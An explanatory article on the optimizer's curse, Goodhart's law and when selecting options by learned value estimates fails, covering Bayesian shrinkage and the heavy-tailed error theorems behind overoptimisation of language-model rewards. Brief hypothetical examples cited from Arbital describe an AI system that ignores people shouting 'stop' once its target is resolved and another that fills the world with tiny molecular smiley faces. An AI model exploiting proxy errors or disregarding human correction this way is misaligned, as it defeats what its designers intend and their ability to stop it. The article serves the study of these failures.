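# Accuracy of a consequentialist agent's learned value estimates at extreme options

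## What it means for a value estimate to be accurate at the extremes

A consequentialist agent is a human or artificial decision-maker that predicts what each of its options would lead to, estimates how good that would be, and takes the option with the highest estimate. If it learned its estimates from limited experience, some of them will be wrong. The options it takes are also at the extreme of its estimates, where it usually has the least experience. Economists and decision analysts encountered several forms of the question of whether learned estimates can stay accurate at that extreme before it became a central question in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend.

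A manager with one vacancy has a stack of applications. Each applicant is an option, which means anything an agent can choose, such as an action, a plan, a policy (a standing rule for acting) or, for a language model, a written answer. The manager's world model is the learned part of her judgement that predicts what an option would lead to, such as how quickly an applicant would learn the software or whether they would quarrel with the warehouse staff. She then gives each predicted outcome a number and hires the applicant with the highest one. Her value model is the whole learned process that turns an application into a number, including the world model. The base distribution is the distribution from which options come before any selection by estimated value. Here, it is the mix of good and bad applicants who apply. For a language model that writes many answers and keeps the one with the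 highest score, it is the distribution of answers the model writes before any selection.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses a stronger definition of consequentialist planning, in which a system chooses outputs because they best satisfy preferences over outcomes, and those preferences stay the same across tasks and extend beyond the current one. The essay argues that the case for training producing such planning by default is unconvincing, since a system might pursue a goal competently because a prompt asked for it, then drop that goal in the next conversation. This raises serious doubt about forecasts of AI systems with lasting ambitions of their own. It matters much less for accuracy at the extremes, because a system that scores its options for a single task and takes the top one is already just as exposed to errors in its value model.

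Let V be an option's true value by the standard that is meant to count, U its estimated value, and X the error, so that U = V + X. If a hiring manager gives an applicant a score of 90 and the applicant's true value is 70, the error is +20. This calculation assumes that U and V are on the same scale, which they may not be. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of when maximising a simplified measure does harm, Neth notes that decision theorists normally treat a utility function as unique only up to the choice of zero point and unit. If the manager doubles every score, she still hires the same person, but the errors change.

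### Whose standard, and where the error comes in

True value by whose lights? Suppose the firm's owner told the manager to find people who sell well, hoping that this would amount to finding people who keep customers happy. The manager can be wrong about who will sell well, and the owner can be wrong that selling well is the thing to want. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, keeps these apart with an extra letter. V is what people truly value, T is the formal target they gave the AI system in the hope that it captures V, and U is the system's current estimate of T. The total error then splits in two:

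U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

Learning about the world shrinks the first bracket but need not shrink the second. In Arbital's example, a system's target depends, by some formula, on human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it treats human behaviour as evidence about its target and heeds a warning not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain, resolves its uncertainty, and finds that the formula favours feeding people heroin. People shouting "stop" then gives it no new information about its target.

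If V is the agent's own standard, errors in the agent's value estimates come from ignorance, and the agent has a motive to correct them. The agent may have no motive to correct errors measured against the designers' standard, and some of those errors can remain even with perfect knowledge. Alignment researchers mostly mean the designers' standard, and V has that meaning except where the dispute is over an agent's own values.

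Independently of that distinction, the agent can predict the wrong consequences, or it can predict the right ones and misjudge how good they are. Say the manager expects an applicant to bring in twelve clients and scores that outcome at 90. He brings in six, which she would have scored at 70, so 20 points of her error come from prediction. He won those six by promising discounts that the firm cannot honour, and his true value is 40. The other 30 points come from evaluation, and she would have made that error even if she had foreseen the six clients exactly. She can see that her forecast was wrong when only six clients arrive, but she will keep scoring that outcome at 70 until she learns about the discounts from something other than her own scoring.

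The simplified measures Neth lists also show how an evaluation can go wrong. A measure can leave out features that matter, which is Neth's main case. It can include the right features but give them the wrong weights. Or it can track something else that tends to correlate with what matters, as when a health programme counts steps.

### Three meanings of "accurate"

The tail is the small fraction of options with the highest estimated values. Saying that U is accurate there can mean that its error on each of these options is small. It can also mean that the scores are calibrated, so that options scored around 90 are worth 90 on average, or that choosing by score brings more true value as the agent compares more options.

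These differ even in a simple case. Suppose applicants' true values follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The manager's errors also follow a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and are unrelated to true value, so her estimates are right on average across all applicants. She hires the applicant she scores highest.

| Applicants compared | Average score of the hire (U) | Average true value of the hire (V) | Average error (X) |
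|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| 50 | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 23 |

Scores have a standard deviation of about 14 because the spreads of merit and error combine. The best of a thousand draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 96 on average. Merit and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of the winner's lead over 50, and the score overstates the winner's true value by 23 points. This is an instance of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. Each larger pool still gives her a better colleague, so error never makes reading more applications a mistake. If she could see true value directly, she would get about 82 from the pool of a thousand, about nine points more than she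 gets by relying on scores.

In this example, she can restore calibration simply by halving each score's distance from 50, which makes her hires' scores match their true values on average. She would still hire the same people, and each hire's true value would still typically differ from the corrected score by about seven points.

Small errors on every option are the hardest of the three standards to meet, but they give the strongest guarantee. If no error exceeds 2 points in either direction, the hire is within 4 points of the best applicant in the pool, because the manager can have overrated the hire by at most 2 and underrated the best applicant by at most 2. Few learned estimates come with such a guarantee. For an agent that has to choose something, it matters whether choosing options with high scores leads to better results. Calibration starts to matter when the agent uses the size of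 the score as well as the ranking, for instance to set a salary or to decide whether the best option is worth taking at all.

Selection can also fail to different degrees. As the pool grows, true value might level off, fall back to the average of the base distribution, or sink below it. Neth calls it proxy failure when true value eventually falls while the measure rises. Researchers working on language models usually call this overoptimisation.

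### Measuring selection pressure

Selection pressure is how strongly choice favours high estimates. The table measures it by the number of options compared, which is also the usual measure for language models. In best-of-N, a program draws N answers independently from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest estimated value.

Selection can also mean setting a threshold on the measure and permitting every state above it, as in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The threshold can be set as a fraction, as when a manager shortlists the top tenth of all possible applicants and picks one at random. This is a little stricter than taking the best of ten random applicants, because a group of ten will include nobody from the top tenth about 35% of the time.

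Neither count is much use when nobody draws options one at a time, for example when developers train a language model until it habitually writes high-scoring answers. KL divergence covers that case. It compares the distribution P of options the agent now chooses with the base distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all options x. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as P puts weight on options that are rare in Q. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Picking at random from the top fraction q makes every option in that fraction 1/q times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/q). This is 2.30 nats for the top tenth and 6.91 for the top thousandth.

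For best-of-N, the divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Several earlier papers had used this formula as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model can give just two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat one. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that it is exact if there are infinitely many possible answers, each has a different score, and the scores are distributed continuously without gaps.

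Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N draws outscores a fresh draw from the base distribution with probability at most N/(N + 1). This bound is 91% for ten draws and 99.9% for a thousand. Going from ten draws to a thousand can therefore add little to how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, but it pushes the choice much deeper into the tail.

### Light and heavy tails

What lies at the extremes depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if they become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than any exponential. The theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) use the formal definition, in which X has a heavy tail if, for every t > 0, e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows.

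The bell curve is light-tailed. If the manager's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the manager overrates an applicant by more than 20 points about 2.3% of the time and by more than 40 points about 0.003% of the time, so doubling the size of the error makes it roughly 700 times rarer. The Pareto distribution, which economists use for large fortunes, is heavy-tailed. If the chance of an overestimate above x points were (10/x)² for x above 10, errors above 20 points would occur 25% of the time and errors above 40 points 6.25% of the time. Doubling the size of the error would always divide its chance by four. Many small misjudgements in an interview add up to an error that roughly follows a bell curve, while the errors of a scoring method that a single forged reference can throw off by any amount are more like the Pareto distribution.

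The distinction matters because U is the sum of true value and error. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, the most likely explanation is that one is enormous and the other is ordinary. A top score might therefore be nearly all true value or nearly all error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of top-scored options falls back to the average for unselected options. A score that can take only finitely many values is bounded and has no heavy tail, but they treat it as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

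### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people call Goodhart's law.

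- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, as in the manager's table.
- Extremal: the highest scores come from a region where the relationship the agent learned no longer holds, as when experience predicts skill well among applicants with two to ten years of it and the top score goes to someone with forty-five.
- Causal: the agent's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when the manager coaches applicants for the aptitude test and then hires on the results.
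- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the measure, as when applicants learn which phrases she rewards and write them in.

In their account, regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, and the four kinds of error often occur together. Selection alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal error. Extremal error is the more worrying of the two for a learned value model, because its size depends on which option the agent picks, and the table's simple arithmetic no longer applies.

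Goodhart's curse is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law acting together on an AI system's values. Arbital's entry on it says that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", but gives two contrasting cases. If the goal and the measure follow a joint bell curve with positive correlation, choosing the option with the highest measure is the best available strategy and will probably achieve a great deal of the goal. But a system that learned to produce smiles as a stand-in for happiness could do best by its own measure by making tiny molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. A world arranged for real happiness would have more smiles than usual, though only a minute fraction of the number possible, while the world with the most smiles would have almost no happiness. Arbital treats this asymmetry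 as a hint about the missing condition.

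## Why choosing the highest estimate selects for error

The hiring manager's scores were unbiased, yet the person she hired from ten applicants was worth on average 11 points less than their score. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that almost anyone who chooses the highest of several uncertain estimates can expect a similar shortfall. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each of a client's alternatives and recommend the highest. These estimates contain errors because an analysis might cost $50,000 when an exact answer would cost millions.

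The proof needs only two inequalities, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Call the estimates unbiased if, for any fixed true values, each U averages out to its own V over the errors that might occur. Let c be the option the agent chooses, the one with the highest U, and let b be the option that is really best, the one with the highest V. Then

U_c − V_c ≥ U_c − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b

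The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no option scores higher than c. The right-hand side averages zero because b's estimate is unbiased. So the average error of the chosen option, which Smith and Winkler call the expected disappointment, is zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an explainer on their paper, adds that this average is zero only if the agent is certain to choose the best option.

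The argument does not require the errors to follow a particular distribution, to be independent, or to be equally large for every option. The asymmetry arises because b is the same option whatever the errors turn out to be, while c depends on them, and an option with a large positive error is more likely to become c.

In auctions, the same effect is called the winner's curse. Several oil companies estimate the value of one field, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win it. According to a review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. The review also covers classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four earned part of the profit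 that theory predicted. Some of this may be hubris, since auctions also select for habitually optimistic bidders, so the figures do not isolate the effect of unbiased error.

### How large the disappointment gets

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error because the options are worth nothing. If the standard deviation were $1 million, someone who chose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be $850,000 too optimistic. Adding more options increases the expected error, but each additional option increases it by less.

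| Options compared | Expected disappointment (standard deviations of the error) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The growth is slow because a bell curve thins out faster and faster, so each further standard deviation takes many more options to reach than the last. For very large n, the expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 log n). It grows faster if the errors are heavy-tailed. Even with a bell curve, an error of 3.24 standard deviations is large if the standard deviation is large compared with the real differences between options.

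Errors that the options share inflate the chosen estimate less than independent errors do. Take two options of equal true value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is 5 too high on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen estimate's average error is zero. If they always err in opposite directions, the agent picks an estimate that is 10 too high every time. Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation to be the usual case in practice because, for instance, different plans for developing one oil field all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there.

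Real differences between the options also reduce disappointment. Smith and Winkler gave three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and kept the noise at 1. An error in their simulation made the disappointment figures they printed wrong, and they published the right ones in a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the incorrect figures.

| Gap between options (Δ) | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
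|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse still shrinks as the gap between the best option and the others grows, but much more slowly than the paper first suggested. When the gap is as large as the noise, the correct figure is about two and a half times the printed one.

### Disappointment and bad choices

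An agent can overestimate the option it picks even when no better option was available. When all three options are worth zero, it overestimates its choice by 0.85 but loses nothing by choosing it. When Δ is 1, the overestimate falls to 0.54, but the agent picks the wrong option 27% of the time and gives up about 0.32 of true value on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says that the problem is over-optimism about the result and that the decisions themselves may be sound. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, treats regret over the choice and overestimation of the winner as separate targets, and finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

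As in the manager's case, taking the top score is still the best rule if the options come from one population and their estimates all have bell-curve errors of the same size. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator comparing 30 charities. The charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the top-ranked charity by about 50 lives per million dollars, but that charity was in fact the best one slightly more than half the time.

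Choosing the highest estimate can work poorly when some estimates are much noisier than others. In titotal's next simulation, 15 "speculative" charities were as good on average as 15 "grounded" ones, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities and choosing the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

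The noisiest options can have the highest estimates even when they are much worse. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, with noise of $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with noise of $100. An agent that takes the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about 90% of the time, and its choice will be worth about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for picking at random.

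When some estimates are noisier than others, more selection can make the outcome worse, which never happened with the equal errors in the manager's table. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates a trader who buys profit forecasts for random dates in the coming month and sells on the date with the highest forecast. When the forecasts are exact, buying more of them always raises her average profit. When each forecast is unbiased but noisier the further ahead it looks, buying more eventually lowers her average profit, until she would do better to sell on a random date. This happens because the more dates she samples, the more likely it is that a forecast for late in the month will exceed the true maximum by chance.

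A pass mark has a similar effect. *Decision System Engineering* finds that when an evaluator admits everyone above a fixed raw score, too many people get in from the group with noisier scores, and those admitted from that group are worse.

### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. This is the prior, the agent's view of an option before it sees the score. Suppose also that the error is independent of true value and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Once the agent has seen a score u, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of each possible true value v proportional to

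exp(−(v − m)² / 2τ²) · exp(−(u − v)² / 2σ²)

The first factor favours values near the prior mean, and the second favours values near the score. Their product is another bell curve, with its mean at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (v − m)/τ² = (u − v)/σ², and solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = m + α(u − m), where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is the posterior mean, the expected true value given the score. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage because it moves every score towards the prior mean. When the noise is as large as the spread of true values, α is one half, which is why the manager could correct her scores by halving their distance from 50. The amount of shrinkage depends only on the ratio of σ to τ, so an option with twice the noise needs no extra shrinkage if the true values in its population are also twice as spread out.

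Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Option A scores 10 with a noise standard deviation of 1, so α = 25/26 and its corrected value is 9.6. Option B scores 12 with a noise standard deviation of 10, so α = 25/125 and its corrected value is 2.4. The chance that B is better is about 6%, and B would need a score of 48 to match A's corrected value. In titotal's simulation, α was 0.8 for grounded charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. With that correction, the evaluator chose a grounded charity about 90% of the time and saved more lives than with any other rule titotal tried.

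Picking the option with the highest corrected value does not bring the curse back. Let V_i be option i's true value, let P_i be its posterior mean given all the scores, and let k be the option with the highest P. The scores determine k, and the average true value of option k given those scores is P_k by definition. The average of V_k − P_k is therefore zero for every possible set of scores, however many options the agent compares. The same is not true of raw estimates, which average out to the truth when the true values stay fixed and the errors vary. An agent making a choice knows the scores, so it has to average over the possible true values instead.

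The choices also improve. If j is the option with the highest raw score, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that

E[V_k] − E[V_j] = E[P_k − P_j] ≥ 0

because k has the highest posterior mean by construction. The corrected ranking does at least as well on average, and strictly better if the two rankings sometimes disagree about which option is best by enough to matter.

In *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), Gelman tested how accurate posterior means remain after selection. He simulated a million effects with a standard deviation of 0.5, measured each with noise of 1, and kept the measurements more than two standard errors from zero, roughly the usual test of statistical significance. The selected measurements had an average size of 2.45, while their true effects averaged 0.56, and 14% of the measurements had the wrong sign. When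 he used posterior means and applied the equivalent test, only 62 of the million passed. Those posterior means averaged 0.95, and their true effects averaged 0.97.

An agent with no prior can still get an unbiased forecast by estimating each option's value twice, independently. It chooses an option using the first set of estimates and forecasts the result from the second, whose errors did not influence the choice. Machine-learning researchers do this when they select a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another. This keeps the forecast from being too high on average, but an agent that ranks options by the first set alone will still favour those with noisy estimates.

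In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, an agent updates its estimate of an action's value using the highest estimated value among the actions that could follow. The agent uses the same estimates to select the next action and to value it, so the update is too high on average even if every estimate was unbiased beforehand. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to select the action and the other to value it.

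### When the prior or the noise levels are wrong

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), which introduced many alignment researchers to the problem, calls the solution "rather straightforward". Several readers replied that they did not know where the prior would come from. The proof that posterior means avoid the curse assumes that the agent's prior matches the actual distribution of true values. If the prior is much too wide, α is close to 1 and the correction hardly changes the estimates. An error about noise is just as damaging. If the agent believed that option B's noise was 2 instead of 10, B's corrected value would be 10.3 and B would again beat A.

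Arbital objects that if the prior or the noise estimates contain large flaws somewhere, a search over a very wide space of options should "seek out and blow up any flaws". Suppose an agent compares 1,000 options with true values from the same prior as before and real noise of 10, but wrongly believes that the noise is 1 for ten of them. The best of the other 990 has a corrected value and a true value of about 7. But about 94% of the time the agent will choose one of the ten, with a corrected value of around 17 and a true value of around 3.6. An agent that compared only ten options from the same population would usually encounter none of the mislabelled 1%, so the flaw would rarely affect its choice.

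Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions would come from, and proposes doing without a prior. The agent sets a value it needs to reach, then picks the option whose estimate can be furthest off, relative to that option's error scale, while the option still reaches that value. If the agent needs 5, option A's estimate can be off by 5 times its error scale and option B's by 0.7 times, so the agent picks A. The method still depends on the error scales, and it would also favor an option whose scale is too small.

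According to Arbital, a search over a large space can also succeed if the estimates are very precise, if the options share most of their errors, or if the best options are better than the rest by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. Each of these conditions reduces the optimizer's curse even before the agent corrects its estimates. An agent without them needs an accurate prior and accurate noise levels, at least for the options it might choose.

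Gelman argued in 2016 that a large number of comparisons provides information, which an agent can use to estimate its prior. The variance of the scores is τ² + σ², where τ² is the variance of the true values and σ² is the noise variance. If 1,000 scores have a variance of 125 and the noise variance is 100, the true values must have a variance of about 25. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, uses the whole set of options to estimate the prior and each option's value together. In his 2026 remarks, Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis for choices among many options with different levels of uncertainty, and that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently used it in 2007 for trees of two-way decisions.

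This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody knows the prior, but it is a weaker reply to Arbital's objection, because the calculation assumes the noise level is known and treats the options as members of one population. A hierarchical model could detect the ten mislabelled options if it were fitted to them as a group, since their scores would be about twice as spread out as expected with a noise level of 1. Flaws scattered among options that have nothing else in common would be much harder to detect.

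Geneticists, who test huge numbers of DNA variants and follow up the strongest results, have a method that does not even assume a shape for the prior. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the statistician Bradley Efron's use of Tweedie's formula, which for errors with standard deviation σ reads

E[V | U = u] = u + σ² · d/du log p(u)

Here p(u) is the density of the scores, which the agent can observe. If scores are thinning out quickly around u, the slope is steeply negative and the correction is large. But the agent must estimate that slope at the top score, where there are few other scores to estimate it from. *Assessing the Probability that a Finding Is Genuine*, also on genetic studies, likewise stresses that the probabilities most need to be accurate for the top results.

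Some evidence suggests that approximate priors work in practice. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (2025) tested Bayesian estimates on simulated trials. Among statistically significant results, the raw estimates overstated the effect by 0.21 on average, while the Bayesian estimates were off by −0.01. But passing a significance test is mild selection compared with finding the best of a million options. In the trader's simulation, a Bayesian method made more forecasts helpful again, even though none of the hypotheses in her prior exactly matched the real profit curve. However, she already knew a great deal about the problem, because she knew that the curve was smooth and had a single peak.

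Correcting for the optimiser's curse is difficult in charity evaluation. As titotal points out, an evaluator never sees a charity's true effect, so it must guess both the spread of true effects and the size of the errors. Ignoring errors shared across estimates leads to overcorrection. GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of these difficulties. It does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment.

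Alignment researcher Abram Demski once held that Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional error, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Demski argues that guarantees for Bayesian methods usually require at least one hypothesis in the prior to be exactly true, and an agent that is a small part of the world cannot represent the whole of it. Without that guarantee, an agent can repeatedly see that its estimates were too high and still fail to correct them. Demski would also require the estimates to be calibrated, so that no systematic adjustment could improve them. But an agent learns calibration from experience, and it has little experience of extreme scores. *AISC team report* (2023) argues that the best-scored actions usually lie away from the regions where designers have data about true value, so the agent relies most on its prior where nobody has checked it.

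A broad prior gives some weight to every plausible view of what is valuable. Demski argues that an agent maximising a weighted average of several value functions can still sacrifice one of them completely to satisfy the others. For example, if it thinks paperclips and staples are equally likely to be the only thing of value, it may make only whichever takes fewer resources. Unless the right value function has more than half the weight, averaging alone doesn't guarantee that the agent will satisfy it at all. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, answered that this holds only if true value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If true value instead falls steeply whenever something important is missing, and the agent's prior includes that fact, options that leave out something important will also score badly in the average. Armstrong thought they both accepted that this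 information would reduce the problem, but he left open whether it could remove it.

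## When error is independent of true value

An agent that knows its prior and its noise levels exactly can correct every score, but it may still find that, above some point, higher scores no longer mean better options. Whether that happens depends on how its errors are distributed. The simplest case is when error is independent of true value, so an option's true value V gives no information about the error in its score U. Suppose the agent picks at random among all options that score at least t. As t increases without limit, the average true value of its pick, E[V | U ≥ t], can grow without limit, level off, or fall back to the average of the base distribution.

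When true value and error both follow a normal distribution, as in the hiring example, expected true value rises without limit as the score rises. Each extra point of score adds α points of true value on average, where the shrinkage factor α = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) is the same at every score. If the hiring manager's errors had nine times the variance of merit, each extra point of score would still add a tenth of a point of merit on average. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe how one of them had taken Goodhart's law to mean that hard enough selection on any imperfect measure fails, and then encountered this linear relationship as an objection. They came to find the objection "a little too rosy" because it relies on the very thin tails of the normal distribution.

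### The cheaper route to a high score

A very high score requires a lot of true value, a lot of error, or some of each. The top-scored options mostly have whichever combination is least improbable. Improbability here is the negative logarithm of the probability density, in nats, and each additional nat makes an outcome about 2.7 times rarer. The table shows the improbability of a score of 10 when V and X have the same distribution, leaving out constant factors.

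| How the density falls | Cost of 5 from value and 5 from error | Cost of 10 from one and 0 from the other |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−x²/2), normal | 25 | 50 |
| e^(−x), exponential | 10 | 10 |
| e^(−√x), heavy-tailed | 4.5 | 3.2 |

If true value and error have the same normal distribution, a high score is much more likely to come from an even split between them than from a lopsided one, so top-scored options have plenty of both. If both are exponential, every split is equally likely. If both have heavy tails, a top score is most likely to come almost entirely from one source, with even odds of it being true value or error. Thomas and Kwa note that for tails of the form e^(−x^c), the change from even to lopsided splits occurs at c = 1.

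A small difference in scale then determines whether the highest scores come mostly from true value or from error. Suppose true values have half the scale of errors, so that the probability of a true value of s falls as e^(−√(2s)) and the probability of an error of s falls as e^(−√s). At a score of 100, options that owe their score to error outnumber the others by roughly 60 to 1. At a score of 400, the ratio is roughly 4,000 to 1. If both distributions were normal with the same difference in scale, a fifth of every extra point would still be true value.

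### The two theorems

Thomas and Kwa proved a theorem for each of these two cases in a follow-up post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and Kwa and colleagues restate both. Each theorem assumes that X and V are independent.

The theorem for heavy-tailed error has three further conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that if X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
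- V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. Precisely, for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V], the average of unselected options.

The second condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. The ratio approaches 2 because a very large sum almost always comes from one very large error, which can be either of the two errors. Log-normal and Pareto distributions satisfy the condition, and so do distributions with tails like e^(−x^a), where a is between 0 and 1.

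The proof weights each possible true value v by P(X > t − v), the chance that error supplies the rest of the score. It uses a boundary h that grows much more slowly than t. Nearly all options have true values between −h and h, and over that range the error's tail is so flat that P(X > t − v) hardly differs from P(X > t). Selection therefore leaves the distribution of these values almost unchanged. The proof must then show that values outside the range contribute nothing in the limit. True values below −h are rare. Those between h and t − h also require a fairly large error, and for subexponential errors that combination is much rarer than a single huge error. True values above t − h require little or no error, but each is about t or larger, so their contribution vanishes only if their relative frequency falls faster than 1/t, which the third condition guarantees.

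The theorem for light-tailed error requires that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t increases, that V has a finite mean, and that V has no upper bound. Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit as t increases.

Its proof is short. Pick any value c, and compare options worth less than c with options worth more than c + 1. To reach a score of t, the first group needs an error above t − c, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for the second. So among the selected options, the ratio of the first group to the second is at most

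[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)]

The first factor goes to zero and the second is fixed, so the better group eventually makes up almost all of the selected options, however rare that group was at the start. Selection also cannot lower the average true value within the worse group, because error is independent of true value and so selection favours higher values there too. The overall average therefore eventually exceeds c, whatever c we chose.

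The condition on X implies a tail that falls faster than any exponential, but it also excludes tails that fall in large jumps. Suppose true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the only possible large errors are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with an error of x having a probability of about e^(−x^1.5). As the threshold rises past 100, true value has to make up the difference, and its average climbs to nearly 250. Beyond that, an error of 1,000 is the more likely explanation, and the average drops to about zero until the threshold passes 1,000. This rise and fall repeats at each larger error, so the average never converges.

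Kwa and colleagues checked both results by simulating best-of-N with N from 1 to 65,536, running 100 trials. They gave true value a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, which made the correlation between score and true value about 0.89. With normal error, the winner's true value rose across the whole range of N. With error from a log-normal distribution or one of two Student-t distributions (bell-like curves with power-law tails), it rose and then fell. In five of the six pairings of these errors with a true-value distribution, the decline began at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, which paired the lighter-tailed Student-t error with a heavy-tailed true value, the peak came at a much larger N. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, selection never raised true value noticeably.

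### What happens inside the shortlist

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model but measure the correlation between score and true value among the top fraction q of options. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero and strong when it turns negative.

With normal distributions they find a very weak law, in which the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. In the hiring example it is 0.71 among all applicants, 0.30 in the top hundredth and about 0.18 in the top millionth. The correlation falls because applicants near the top all have nearly the same score, so differences in score explain little of the variation in merit. But the average merit of the shortlist keeps rising as the manager raises the cutoff score, so a weak law in this sense is no reason to stop selecting.

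Most of the other cases give true value a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If errors are exponential, the average true value of the options whose estimates clear a bar rises until the bar reaches 1, then stays constant. Above 1, every option needs some error to clear the bar. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that the amount by which they exceed a threshold has the same distribution however high the threshold is, so raising the bar further doesn't change the average. The average levels off at 0.58 if the mean error is 1, and at 0.90 if the mean error is 0.1.

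Power-law errors produce the strong law. When such an error exceeds a high bar, the excess tends to be proportional to the bar. Suppose the error's density falls as x^(−3.5) and the required score is 10. Worthless options need an error of at least 10, and those that qualify score 16.7 on average. Options worth 1 need an error of only 9, and those that qualify score 16 on average. Among qualifying options, the worthless ones therefore tend to rank above the best ones, and an agent that raises the required score discards good options faster than bad ones. As the required score increases, the average true value of the qualifying options rises at first, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5.

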